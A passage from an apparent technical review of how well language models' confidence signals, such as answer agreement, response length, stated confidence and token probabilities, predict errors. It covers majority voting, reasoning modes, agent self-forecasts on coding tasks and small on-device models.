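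He wanted to know how often a model's wrong answers coincide. For a problem with n wrong samples, of which nₐ give the wrong answer a, the collision index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

C is the chance that two wrong samples, drawn at random, give the same answer. Suppose two of eight samples are right. If the six wrong ones are all different, C is 0 and the right answer wins the vote. If they split 4, 1 and 1, C is 12/30 = 0.4 and a wrong answer wins.

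The next table compares the average collision index with reasoning on and off. The last two columns give the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right. Althoubi calls these problems the danger zone, because on the other problems the right answer wins almost regardless of how the errors are spread. AMC, like AIME, is a mathematics competition, and the MMLU-Pro questions have ten options.

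| Test and model size | Collision, on | Collision, off | Danger zone, on | Danger zone, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.509 | 0.379 | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.487 | 0.297 | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| AIME, 8B | 0.263 | 0.141 | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| AIME, 32B | 0.193 | 0.096 | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| AMC, 8B | 0.253 | 0.218 | 6.0% | 30.5% |
| AMC, 32B | 0.594 | 0.163 | 4.8% | 31.4% |
| GPQA, 8B | 0.771 | 0.650 | 33.9% | 47.0% |
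| GPQA, 32B | 0.744 | 0.609 | 27.3% | 38.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.748 | 0.601 | 15.0% | 21.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.771 | 0.590 | 11.4% | 18.6% |

Reasoning raised the collision index in all ten comparisons. If it had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since they involve only two models, and the 95% intervals for four of the ten differences include zero, but the consistent direction is still good evidence of an effect.

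A model makes fewer errors when it reasons, and the remaining errors are on harder problems. This alone could change how often its errors coincide. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model had at least two wrong samples on 25 problems with reasoning and on 117 without. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both versions had at least two wrong samples. The index again rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems, by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 before the restriction.

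He also reports that reasoning reduced the number of different answers the smaller model gave to MATH-500 from 522 to 339. This drop is less informative, because a more accurate model would give fewer different answers even if its errors were just as varied.

Repeated errors make voting less effective, but reasoning also shrinks the danger zone, from an average of 37% of problems to 14%. Both figures include problems that no vote can get right because none of the samples is correct. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised accuracy by 1.1 points in the four models that reasoned and by 3.5 points in the four that didn't. Althoubi points out that this comparison is misleading because the reasoning models had fewer errors to remove. Voting cut errors by a quarter in both groups.

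Within the danger zone, when at least one sample was right, the vote found the right answer in 9.8% of cases for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This is consistent with repeated errors making voting worse, but with so few problems the difference could be chance. Reasoning also does not seem to have a large effect on how well agreement works as a signal. The AUROC of agreement was slightly lower with reasoning on for both model sizes, for example 0.939 compared with 0.956 for the larger model on MATH-500.

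### Weighted votes and a signal that changes direction

Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting or selecting samples by confidence, which might help if wrong answers coincide more often. Across eight models and five tests, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote after correction for multiple comparisons. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the majority vote in 98.5% of cases. When the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, which would raise overall accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also found in 2022 that weighting votes by probability made almost no difference.

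One of the signals, the average log-probability of the tokens in the final answer, even seemed to change direction. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals at once. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the weight on this signal was +0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it. His explanation is that the model has already settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning, so the probability of the final tokens measures how firmly it has settled, which is no advantage when the answer is wrong.

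A negative weight in a combined formula is not enough to support his conclusion that, with reasoning on, high probability predicts error. It shows only that higher probability goes with more errors once agreement and the other signals are taken into account. On its own, higher probability could still go with fewer errors. He also gives no margins of error for the weights, and for the 32-billion-parameter model they were negative with reasoning both on and off.

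Combining all six signals did not help much either. On the four tests not used to fit the formula, the combination's average AUROC was no better than that of agreement alone.

### Failures that begin early and failures that build up

Researchers can test whether a model settles on an answer during its reasoning by looking at the order in which signs of failure appear. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two patterns. In a committed failure, the model takes a wrong path early and follows it with little further uncertainty. In a persistently uncertain failure, the model never settles, and its uncertainty grows throughout the text.

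They measured uncertainty from the token probabilities of a single response, using measures such as the entropy at each token and the gap between the two most probable candidates. They trained a simple predictor of failure on the average and highest value of each measure, and compared versions that used only the first 128 to 2,048 tokens with one that used the whole response. They classed a combination of model and test as committed if a shorter portion predicted failure better, and as persistently uncertain if the whole response predicted it best.

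Their score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects what share of the flagged responses are real failures as the predictor flags more responses. An uninformative signal has a score equal to the failure rate. One of the clearest committed cases is Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters on programming problems, where the score is 0.430 from the first 256 tokens and 0.374 from the whole response. GPT-4o shows the other pattern on MATH-500, and the score rises from 0.376 after 128 tokens to 0.545 at the end.

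The researchers classed 14 of 23 combinations as committed and 9 as persistently uncertain. In the committed group, the early portion of the response had a small advantage over the whole response, 0.013 on average, and for most of the 14 the interval around the difference included zero. All 14 differences were positive, which Thoria and colleagues present as strong support, but a combination had to have a positive difference to be classed as committed. Choosing the best of several early portions also makes it more likely that one will beat the whole response by chance. The distinction is plausible, and a few combinations show it clearly, but there is only weak evidence that it divides models and tests into two real classes.

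The two patterns should need different remedies, since asking again can expose persistent uncertainty but not an error that the model repeats every time. Thoria and colleagues checked this on GPQA with 15 samples per question from three models, one of them classed as committed. In all three, agreement predicted failure much better than single-response uncertainty did, with a score of about 0.78 compared with 0.42. Agreement therefore still worked for the model classed as committed. Using both signals raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045, although the intervals again included zero.

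Their classes also describe a model's failures on a whole test, and individual failures within it may be of either kind. Choosing a remedy for each response would require identifying the kind of failure as it happens, which the study doesn't attempt.

### When the length of the reasoning is informative

Counting the tokens in a response takes very little compute, and in some settings the count is a good predictor of whether the answer is correct. Althoubi found that shorter responses were more often right on MATH-500, where response length predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93 in all eight models. The range was 0.76 to 0.97 across the three open-answer mathematics tests, but 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions.

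An earlier study by Devic and colleagues, which Althoubi discusses, attributed the value of length to reasoning training. On knowledge and multiple-choice tests, they measured AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models. On MATH-500, however, Althoubi's two groups averaged 0.87 and 0.88, and the best result came from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which has no such training. This is probably because hard mathematics problems take longer to work through, with or without a reasoning mode. Multiple-choice answers vary less in length, so length is less useful for predicting errors.

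Length therefore probably works mainly as a measure of difficulty. It can separate a hard problem from an easy one without showing which of two attempts at the same problem went wrong. A limit on response length can also inflate the AUROC of length. With reasoning on, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 hit the limit on 9% of its AIME samples and got 28% of all its AIME samples wrong, so up to a third of its errors may be responses that the limit cut off.

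Other signals can partly reflect response length. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.81 for the smaller Qwen3 model on MATH-500, but the AUROC fell to 0.47 after Althoubi removed the effect of length. As a related precaution, Thoria and colleagues ignored everything a model wrote after its final answer. Without this, their uncertainty measures were much less useful for deciding for which questions repeated sampling could safely be skipped.

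The signal also transfers poorly. In all eight models Althoubi studied, its AUROC was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on the other four tests combined than on MATH-500. A rule such as "distrust anything over 5,000 tokens" would need a new limit for each kind of task.

### Agents that forecast their own success

An agent is a language model that works on a task through a series of actions, such as reading files and running commands. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents can predict their success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test based on real software projects. The required changes averaged 107 lines across about four files, and each attempt could take up to 15 minutes.

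They tested GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all leading models at the end of 2025. A second copy of each model made the forecasts. Before the attempt, it could read the task and the project's files but not run or change any code. During the attempt, it saw the work after 25, 50 and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, once when simply asked to judge it and once when told to look for bugs first. The table gives the AUROC of each forecast.

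| Time of forecast | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| After 25% of the steps | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| After 50% | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| After 75% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| At the end | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| At the end, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The agents solved 35%, 22% and 27% of the tasks respectively. After reviewing the finished work, they estimated average success rates of 73%, 77% and 61%. Before starting, Gemini's average forecast was 99%, so its forecasts could vary very little between tasks. Kaddour and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Barkan and colleagues that found similar overconfidence on coding tasks.

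In all three models, the forecast before the attempt had a higher AUROC than the ordinary review at the end, even though the reviewer has more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change raises the reviewer's confidence and draws attention away from what made the task hard. In one example, the early forecast gave a 45% chance of success because the model might not find the right setting in the Chromium browser. The reviewer later gave a neat-looking piece of code an 82% chance, but the code failed.

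With 100 tasks and so few successes, though, the score of a useless signal has a standard error of 0.06 to 0.07. The difference between 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude could easily be noise, and hardly any figure in the table is clearly above chance. We can conclude that none of these forecasts was strong, but not that early forecasts are better than late ones.

The forecasts made during the work show that calibration can improve even when discrimination does not. GPT's average forecast fell from 67% at the first checkpoint to 47% at the last, and its ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.19. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% to 17%, which was below its true success rate. But average confidence in attempts that would succeed stayed within five percentage points of average confidence in those that would fail. An operator who stopped attempts when confidence fell would therefore have stopped many that were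 going to succeed.

Looking for bugs lowered the ECE at the end from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's forecasts fell by about the same amount for successes and failures, and Platt scaling of its ordinary review gave a far lower ECE of 0.01. Claude and Gemini lowered their forecasts more for failures than for successes, as one would want, but neither difference was statistically significant. Looking for bugs also cost more than twice as much as the ordinary review, at 52 cents per task compared with 23.

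### Do more steps make the signals worse?

Calibration can easily get worse with more steps. If a model's stated confidence is 95% regardless of task length, and it gets each step right 98% of the time, it is slightly underconfident on a one-step task and 28 points overconfident on a twenty-step task. This would happen even if it judged each step as well as before.

The evidence on discrimination is much less clear. Theron's models had AUROCs near 0.5 at the step level, but two of Shen's small Gemma models did no better on single multiple-choice questions. The agents' forecasts also discriminated poorly, whereas the models Meyer and colleagues tested on trivia had AUROCs above 0.9. Those two studies differ in models, subject, difficulty and how they obtained confidence, so comparing them can't show how the number of steps affected discrimination.

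Variation in step count can even make a signal look better at predicting failure. Suppose half of a set of tasks take 5 steps and half take 50, again with 98% accuracy per step. About 90% of the short tasks succeed and 36% of the long ones. A signal that only distinguishes short tasks from long ones has an AUROC of 0.79, although it contains no information about what happened in any given attempt.

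Answer format seems to matter at least as much as the number of steps. The table compares the AUROC of agreement in Althoubi's Qwen3 models on open-answer mathematics and four-option science questions.

| Model | MATH-500, open answers | GPQA, four options | Highest possible on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 0.918 | 0.742 | 0.902 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 0.952 | 0.735 | 0.838 |
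| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 0.939 | 0.773 | 0.927 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 0.956 | 0.772 | 0.876 |

MATH-500 problems take several steps, but agreement predicted correctness very well on them. In Ding's audit of 265,000 samples, agreement also worked best on an open-answer mathematics test and worst on GPQA.

The last column allows for lucky guesses. Althoubi assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, it knows the answer to a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the questions. Even a perfect signal can't pick out the lucky guesses, so its AUROC would be

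K/a + ½ × (1 − K) × c/a

For the 8-billion-parameter model without reasoning, a is 0.508 and c is 0.25, which gives K = 0.344 and a maximum of 0.838. Guessing explains only part of the gap between the two tests, because the model was still 0.10 below the maximum on GPQA but only 0.05 below a perfect score on MATH-500, where lucky guesses are rare. Differences in the questions' subject and difficulty may account for the rest.

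To isolate the effect of step count, an experiment would have to vary the number of steps while keeping the operation, answer format and overall success rate the same. Sinha and colleagues' running-total task would suit this well, because every turn is the same kind of addition and the numbers can be made easier or harder. The researchers measured how accuracy changed with length, but not whether the models' confidence could identify failed runs.

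## Why the signals can be weak in small models

### Stated confidence from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters

Small models on phones and laptops often run with no stronger model or person to check their answers, so their own signals matter more. Shen measured one signal, stated confidence, in eleven instruction-tuned models. Each model answered 1,271 questions from ARC-Challenge and 617 from TruthfulQA, giving an option letter and a whole number for its confidence. Median confidence stayed between 80 and 100% at every model size, while accuracy ranged from 22 to 92%.

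| Model | Accuracy, ARC | AUROC, ARC | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 75.0% | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 87.9% | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 91.8% | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.629 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 26.4% | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 63.5% | 0.533 | 41.6% | 0.468 |
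| Llama 3.1, 8B | 75.8% | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.519 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 25.5% | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 72.6% | 0.544 | 41.2% | 0.527 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 89.2% | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.640 |

For models below 2 billion parameters, every AUROC was between 0.477 and 0.531. On tests of this size, the AUROC of a useless signal has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03, so none of these values clearly differs from chance. The highest AUROC in the study was 0.655. Discrimination improved with size in the Qwen family but hardly at all in the Llama models.

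Shen then tried to certify an error rate of at most 20% for each of the 22 combinations of model and test. Only three passed, and the confidence signal contributed little to two of those. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters answered 99.8% of the ARC questions with an error rate of 8.1%, compared with 8.2% on all the questions. The 7-billion version answered 93.3% with an error rate of 10.8%, compared with 12.1% overall. Only the 14-billion model on TruthfulQA passed because of the signal. It answered 43.6% of the questions, and its error rate fell from 21.5% to 14.2%. No combination passed at a limit of 10%.

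To check whether the prompt caused the overconfidence, Shen reworded it for three of the models and repeated TruthfulQA. The median confidence was still 0.90 to 0.95 and the AUROC 0.54 to 0.58. He concludes that the overconfidence comes from the models rather than from one prompt, but the evidence is limited because he tried only two prompts and both ask for a number.

Cacioli (2026) found much the same in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, a preregistered study of seven models on 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of the confidence figures were 95 or higher. The AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, but these values depend on the few answers with lower confidence.

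### An audit of Apple's on-device model

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the general model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple offers to app developers, who can read its replies but not its token probabilities. On 2,900 factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% and separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.471. On 67.9% of the questions, it gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 80%. Three other models with 3 to 4 billion parameters were also close to chance, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52.

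The wording of the replies was also a poor guide to which answers were wrong. The researchers trained a classifier on fifteen features that a user could see in a confident answer, including its length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55. They then compared several signals on free-text trivia and school mathematics.

| Signal | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, GSM8K |
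|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedging words relative to checking words | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Response length | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Agreement was clearly the best signal on both tests. Response length helped only in mathematics.

Pandey and colleagues used answer agreement to decide when the model should abstain. On 103 factual questions, the model first gave 44 right and 59 wrong answers, an accuracy of 42.7%. With the abstention rule, it answered only 29 questions (28.2% coverage) and got 24 right, an accuracy of 82.8%. The rule therefore removed 54 errors, but also about 20 right answers. Because only 29 answers remained, the 95% interval for their accuracy is wide, from about 64 to 94%.

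The rule had a larger effect on questions with a false premise, such as those about a property of something that doesn't exist. On 76 of these, the share of confident invented answers fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. Part of this drop may come from a general reluctance to answer, since the model also withheld 72% of its answers to ordinary factual questions.

On a phone, the extra samples use more battery, but an app can limit this by drawing them only when an error would be serious. The method needs only the model's text, so a developer can use it without help from Apple.

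### Self-judgement that doesn't get worse with size

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*. They compared three small models with the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose size is not public. The models wrote free-text answers to questions from TruthfulQA, MMLU and the medical test MedMCQA, and a language model graded the answers.

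The researchers computed nine confidence scores for each model. One was P(True), and two were ordinary answer probabilities, with and without correction for length. For the other six, the model compared or judged four answers it had sampled, and two of these six scores included the option "none of the above". For each model and test, the table gives the AUROC of P(True) and of the best of the nine scores.

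| Model | P(True), TruthfulQA | P(True), MMLU | P(True), MedMCQA | Best of nine, TruthfulQA | Best of nine, MMLU | Best of nine, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 3B | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 4, effective 4B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss, 120B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
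| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Accuracy depended strongly on model size. On MedMCQA, for example, GPT-4.1 answered about 45% of questions correctly and Ministral about 20%. The best AUROCs showed no such trend, and Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that small models can judge their own answers as reliably as much larger ones.

Choosing the best of nine scores on the test questions themselves makes every model look better than it would in use. The choice of score also matters more than the choice of model. GPT-4.1's nine AUROCs on TruthfulQA ranged from 0.48 to 0.71, a wider spread than that between the models' best AUROCs. No score was best in every case, so a user would need labelled questions to find the right one. Six of the 15 best values came from ordinary answer probabilities, which involve no self-judgement.

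Using P(True) alone avoids the selection problem, and the small models still compare well with GPT-4.1. But gpt-oss scored almost exactly 0.50 on all three tests, which looks more like a technical failure than poor judgment. It is a reasoning model that normally writes a thinking trace first, so the probability of its next token may be a poor measure of its verdict. Without gpt-oss, the only large model in the comparison is GPT-4.1, which is no longer a leading model.

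### How far the results conflict

The studies appear to conflict mostly because they obtained confidence in different ways. Shen, Cacioli, and Pandey and colleagues used a number that the model wrote, while Kapikiran and colleagues used a probability that the model assigned to a judgement. Hedna and colleagues had already found a large gap between the two measures in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The gap is smaller in a Ministral model of the same size, with 0.50 for stated confidence in the audit of Apple's model and 0.57 to 0.67 for P(True), although the two studies may have used different versions of Ministral. So a small model's probabilities can rank its answers moderately well even when its stated confidence hardly ranks them at all.

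The studies also cover different model sizes. Shen's results were worst below 3 billion parameters, and Kapikiran and colleagues tested no models that small. Gnosis, the trained predictor that reads a model's internal states, did well on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, so the internal states of models under 3 billion can contain useful information. However, Gnosis needed tens of thousands of labelled answers to extract it.

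Kapikiran and colleagues' results still disagree with those of Kadavath and colleagues, who found that self-judgement improved with size. Kadavath and colleagues compared four sizes of one kind of base model and gave it solved examples, while Kapikiran and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models from five families without examples. Differences in training could hide an effect of size in the newer study. Larger models' answers are also harder to sort into right and wrong, as Kadavath and colleagues noted, and this could hide the effect too.

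A signal that separates right from wrong answers equally well is also less useful in a weaker model. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and a system keeps only the highest-scoring 10% of its answers. For Ministral on MedMCQA, with 19% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.74, about half of the answers it keeps would be wrong. For GPT-4.1, with 45% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.67, about 29% would be wrong. A user who wants few errors would therefore get far fewer answers from the smaller model, even though its signal ranks them slightly better.

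*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) gives a severe example on a multilingual reasoning test. In the most confident fifth of their answers, small models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families were wrong 63%, 77% and 86% of the time. Passing questions to a larger model could have corrected 15 to 18% of all answers, but these were not concentrated among the low-confidence ones.

### When voting makes answers worse

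Agreement gave the best signal in Apple's model, but taking the most common answer is a different use of the same samples, and in small models it can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, measured how often this happens. They ran Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 billion, each with 16-bit and 4-bit weights, on 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH-500. For each problem, they compared the answer at temperature zero with the most common of five answers sampled at 0.7. The change follows from simple bookkeeping:

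accuracy after voting = accuracy before + share corrected − share spoiled

All the shares in the table are percentages of the 200 problems.

| Model | Test | Before | Corrected | Spoiled | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 16-bit | GSM8K | 39.0 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 4-bit | GSM8K | 20.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 3, 16-bit | GSM8K | 37.5 | 11.0 | 4.0 | 44.5 |
| Gemma 3, 4-bit | GSM8K | 15.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 17.5 |
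| Qwen2.5, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 22.5 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 28.0 |
| Gemma 3, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 12.0 |

Voting turned a right first answer into a wrong one on 3 to 10.5% of all problems, or 11 to 56% of the problems where the first answer was right. In the worst case, the 4-bit Qwen model on MATH-500, voting made 14 of the 25 right first answers wrong and corrected 8 wrong ones. This left 19 right answers and lowered accuracy from 12.5% to 9.5%.

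That net loss could easily be chance. If each of the 22 changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 14 would occur about 29% of the time. Voting raised accuracy in the other seven cases, by 1.5 to 7 percentage points. There is better evidence that many losses occurred even where voting raised accuracy overall. Some losses would also occur without a vote, because an unreliable model often gets a different result when it answers the same problem again.

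Most of the losses came when the winning answer had very few votes. The 16-bit Qwen model's five samples contained 3.8 different answers on average, and the winner had at most two votes on 72% of the problems. A split of 2, 1, 1 and 1 is typical. If the right answer has only one vote, it loses to a wrong answer that came up twice, perhaps by luck. Winners with at most two votes accounted for 80 to 90% of the spoiled answers, and in 42 to 67% of those cases the right answer was among the five samples.

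When a model's answers are scattered, the winner may have only two votes out of five, an agreement of 0.4. Voting is then unreliable, but a system that can abstain can use the low agreement as a warning. This explains how agreement can work well in Apple's model even though voting adds so little in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

### What it means to hurt most problems

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports that voting over 64 samples lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the 198 GPQA Diamond problems for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and on 65.7% for Llama 3 with 8 billion. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

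Taking the most common answer from many attempts pushes the chance of getting a problem right towards zero or one. Suppose a model answers each of three problems correctly on 20% of attempts, but gives a particular wrong answer to each more often. It answers a fourth problem correctly on 40% of attempts, more often than it gives any wrong answer. With one attempt per problem, its average accuracy is 25%. A large vote gets the first three problems wrong and the fourth right, so accuracy is still 25%, but the chance of success has fallen on three of the four problems.

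The large percentages therefore follow mostly from low accuracy. Qwen's vote is wrong on about 63% of the problems, and nearly all of these count as harmed if single attempts sometimes succeed. On average, the vote is still slightly more accurate than one random attempt.

Agreement didn't identify in advance which problems to vote on. Bahuguna tried a rule that accepted the most common of eight answers if at least 75% agreed and otherwise took a vote over 64 answers. It used about a third fewer samples than always voting, with practically the same accuracy. Agreement did help predict whether Qwen's most common answer was right. That answer was right on 52.5% of the problems with at least 75% agreement, compared with about 30% of the others. For Llama, the figures were 28.6% and 32%. That difference could easily be due to chance, since only 35 problems had such high agreement, and Llama's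 accuracy was close to the guessing level.

### Entropy that mostly measures the reasoning

Bahuguna also tried using the average token entropy of a response to decide when to vote. This failed because the average, like a length-normalized probability, gives the answer no more weight than any other token. In a stored set of Qwen responses, the mean length was 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer letter. If the model were split evenly between two letters, the answer token would have an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats, which would raise the average for a response of that length by only about 0.001. In a sample of 2,560 responses, the average was 0.2232 nats over all tokens, 0.2237 over everything except the answer, and 0.0536 for the answer token. The average therefore reflects uncertainty in the wording of the reasoning and is almost unaffected by uncertainty about the letter.

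Measuring confidence only at the answer token does not solve the problem. Bahuguna measured the token's margin, the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the best alternative. For samples that disagreed with the most common answer to their problem, the typical margin was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one. Bahuguna had registered a threshold for this figure in advance and tested it on 69 problems not used to choose it. The reasoning has apparently settled the choice by the time the model writes the letter, and the model's confidence is as high for a minority answer as for the majority one.

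The margin still helps a little to distinguish right responses from wrong ones across questions. Over all the responses, 82.0% of the right ones and 76.2% of the wrong ones had a margin above 10 nats, a difference of 5.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.9). When Bahuguna compared right and wrong responses to the same question, the difference was −1.4 points (interval −5.0 to 2.1).

Both results can hold at once. Suppose all of a model's attempts at an easy question have the same high margin and 90% are right, while all its attempts at a hard question have the same low margin and 20% are right. Across both questions, right answers tend to have higher margins, but the margin can't distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question. Such a signal could help a user decide which questions to leave unanswered, but it couldn't help a program choose among conflicting answers to one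 question. This may be why weighting votes by probability had so little effect for Wang and colleagues and for Althoubi.

The margin results come from one model, because Bahuguna could not evaluate the planned replication on a second. Signals within a question may exist in other models. Bahuguna cites Iwase and colleagues, who cut off the reasoning of larger reasoning models partway and had them complete it again. The models returned to their original answer more often when the original reasoning was correct.

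*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports that token entropy in models of 360 million to 1 billion parameters was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of models and tests, whether the answers were right or wrong. Repeated samples still disagreed, although samples from a distribution with such low entropy should almost always match. In one example, the reported entropy for the answer D was 0.000 bits, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If D had a probability of 99.9%, three of five samples would differ from it about once in a hundred million attempts. The entropy figures probably don't describe the distribution that produced the samples, so they are weak evidence that token probabilities fail as a confidence signal in models this small.

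### Saturated confidence, unusable replies and low accuracy

These studies offer several reasons why the signals are weak, some much better supported than others. Small models have been measured stating near-maximum confidence, and the resulting ties directly limit how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. Part of the problem seems to be how models express confidence, since Damani and colleagues greatly improved a 7-billion-parameter model's stated confidence by changing only the training reward. Explanations for why instruction-tuned models state such high numbers are still conjecture. Larger models also overstate their confidence, so small size cannot be the only reason.

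Cacioli reports that stated confidence, averaged over the seven models, had a correlation of 0.50 with how easy the question was, and takes this as a sign that the models have information that is lost in the written number. But averaging removes much of the models' individual noise, so the correlation doesn't show how much information any one of them has.

Small models sometimes fail to report their confidence in a usable form. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters followed Shen's format in only 27.7% of its replies, though a more lenient program could recover a confidence figure from 71.6% of them. Ten of the eleven models followed the format more than 96% of the time, so formatting errors can't explain the generally poor AUROCs.

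A badly chosen format can do much more damage. Cacioli replaced the percentage with ten verbal classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the accuracy of five models fell from at least 59% to between 0.2 and 4.2%. The program could still read nearly all of their confidence ratings. The prompt referred to "the answer above" before the models had given one, so they may have given only a class. Cacioli doesn't test this explanation.

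Low accuracy puts a measurable limit on multiple-choice results, because no signal can pick out lucky guesses. The table shows this limit for questions with four options, calculated with the formula Althoubi used.

| Model on ARC-Challenge | Accuracy | Measured AUROC | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 25.5% | 0.516 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 26.4% | 0.531 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.522 | 0.67 |
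| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.492 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 89.2% | 0.509 | 0.98 |

The first two models know so few of the answers that no signal could have done much better. We therefore can't learn from their results how well they monitor themselves. Guessing can't explain the near-chance AUROCs of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, because both answered most questions correctly.

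Low accuracy also increases overconfidence when stated confidence stays about the same. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success at tasks in a computer terminal before starting them. Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters overestimated its success rate by 38 percentage points, Tmax with 9 billion by 22, and the much larger GLM-5.2 by 13. The two 9-billion-parameter models differed by 16 points, so training must matter as well as size. The small models had Brier scores of 0.30 to 0.40, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

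### Missing knowledge and repeated errors

A model may also lack the knowledge needed to check an answer. If it has never learned who wrote a book, it can't tell that a plausible author is wrong. This could naturally explain why a model repeats an error on every sample, but here it is mostly conjecture. One could test it by giving the model the missing fact and checking whether it becomes better at judging an earlier answer. None of the studies of small models above did this.

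The results of Kapikiran and colleagues suggest that having less knowledge does not always weaken the signals. Their models knew much less about medicine than about the general questions in TruthfulQA, but their best AUROCs were not consistently lower. A model can learn to recognize a difficult question without knowing its answer. Knowledge probably matters more when the model has to reject a particular plausible answer.

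Small models also fail in different ways. Mudgal found that Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters gave nearly the same answer on every sample, right or wrong, so disagreement among its answers almost never signalled an error. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the same model gave three different answers in five attempts on average. Mudgal mainly used short multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, while Yang and colleagues had the model reason through mathematics problems. Whether a small model varies or repeats its answers therefore depends at least partly on the task, and a developer can't infer it from the model's size.

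### Compression to 4 bits

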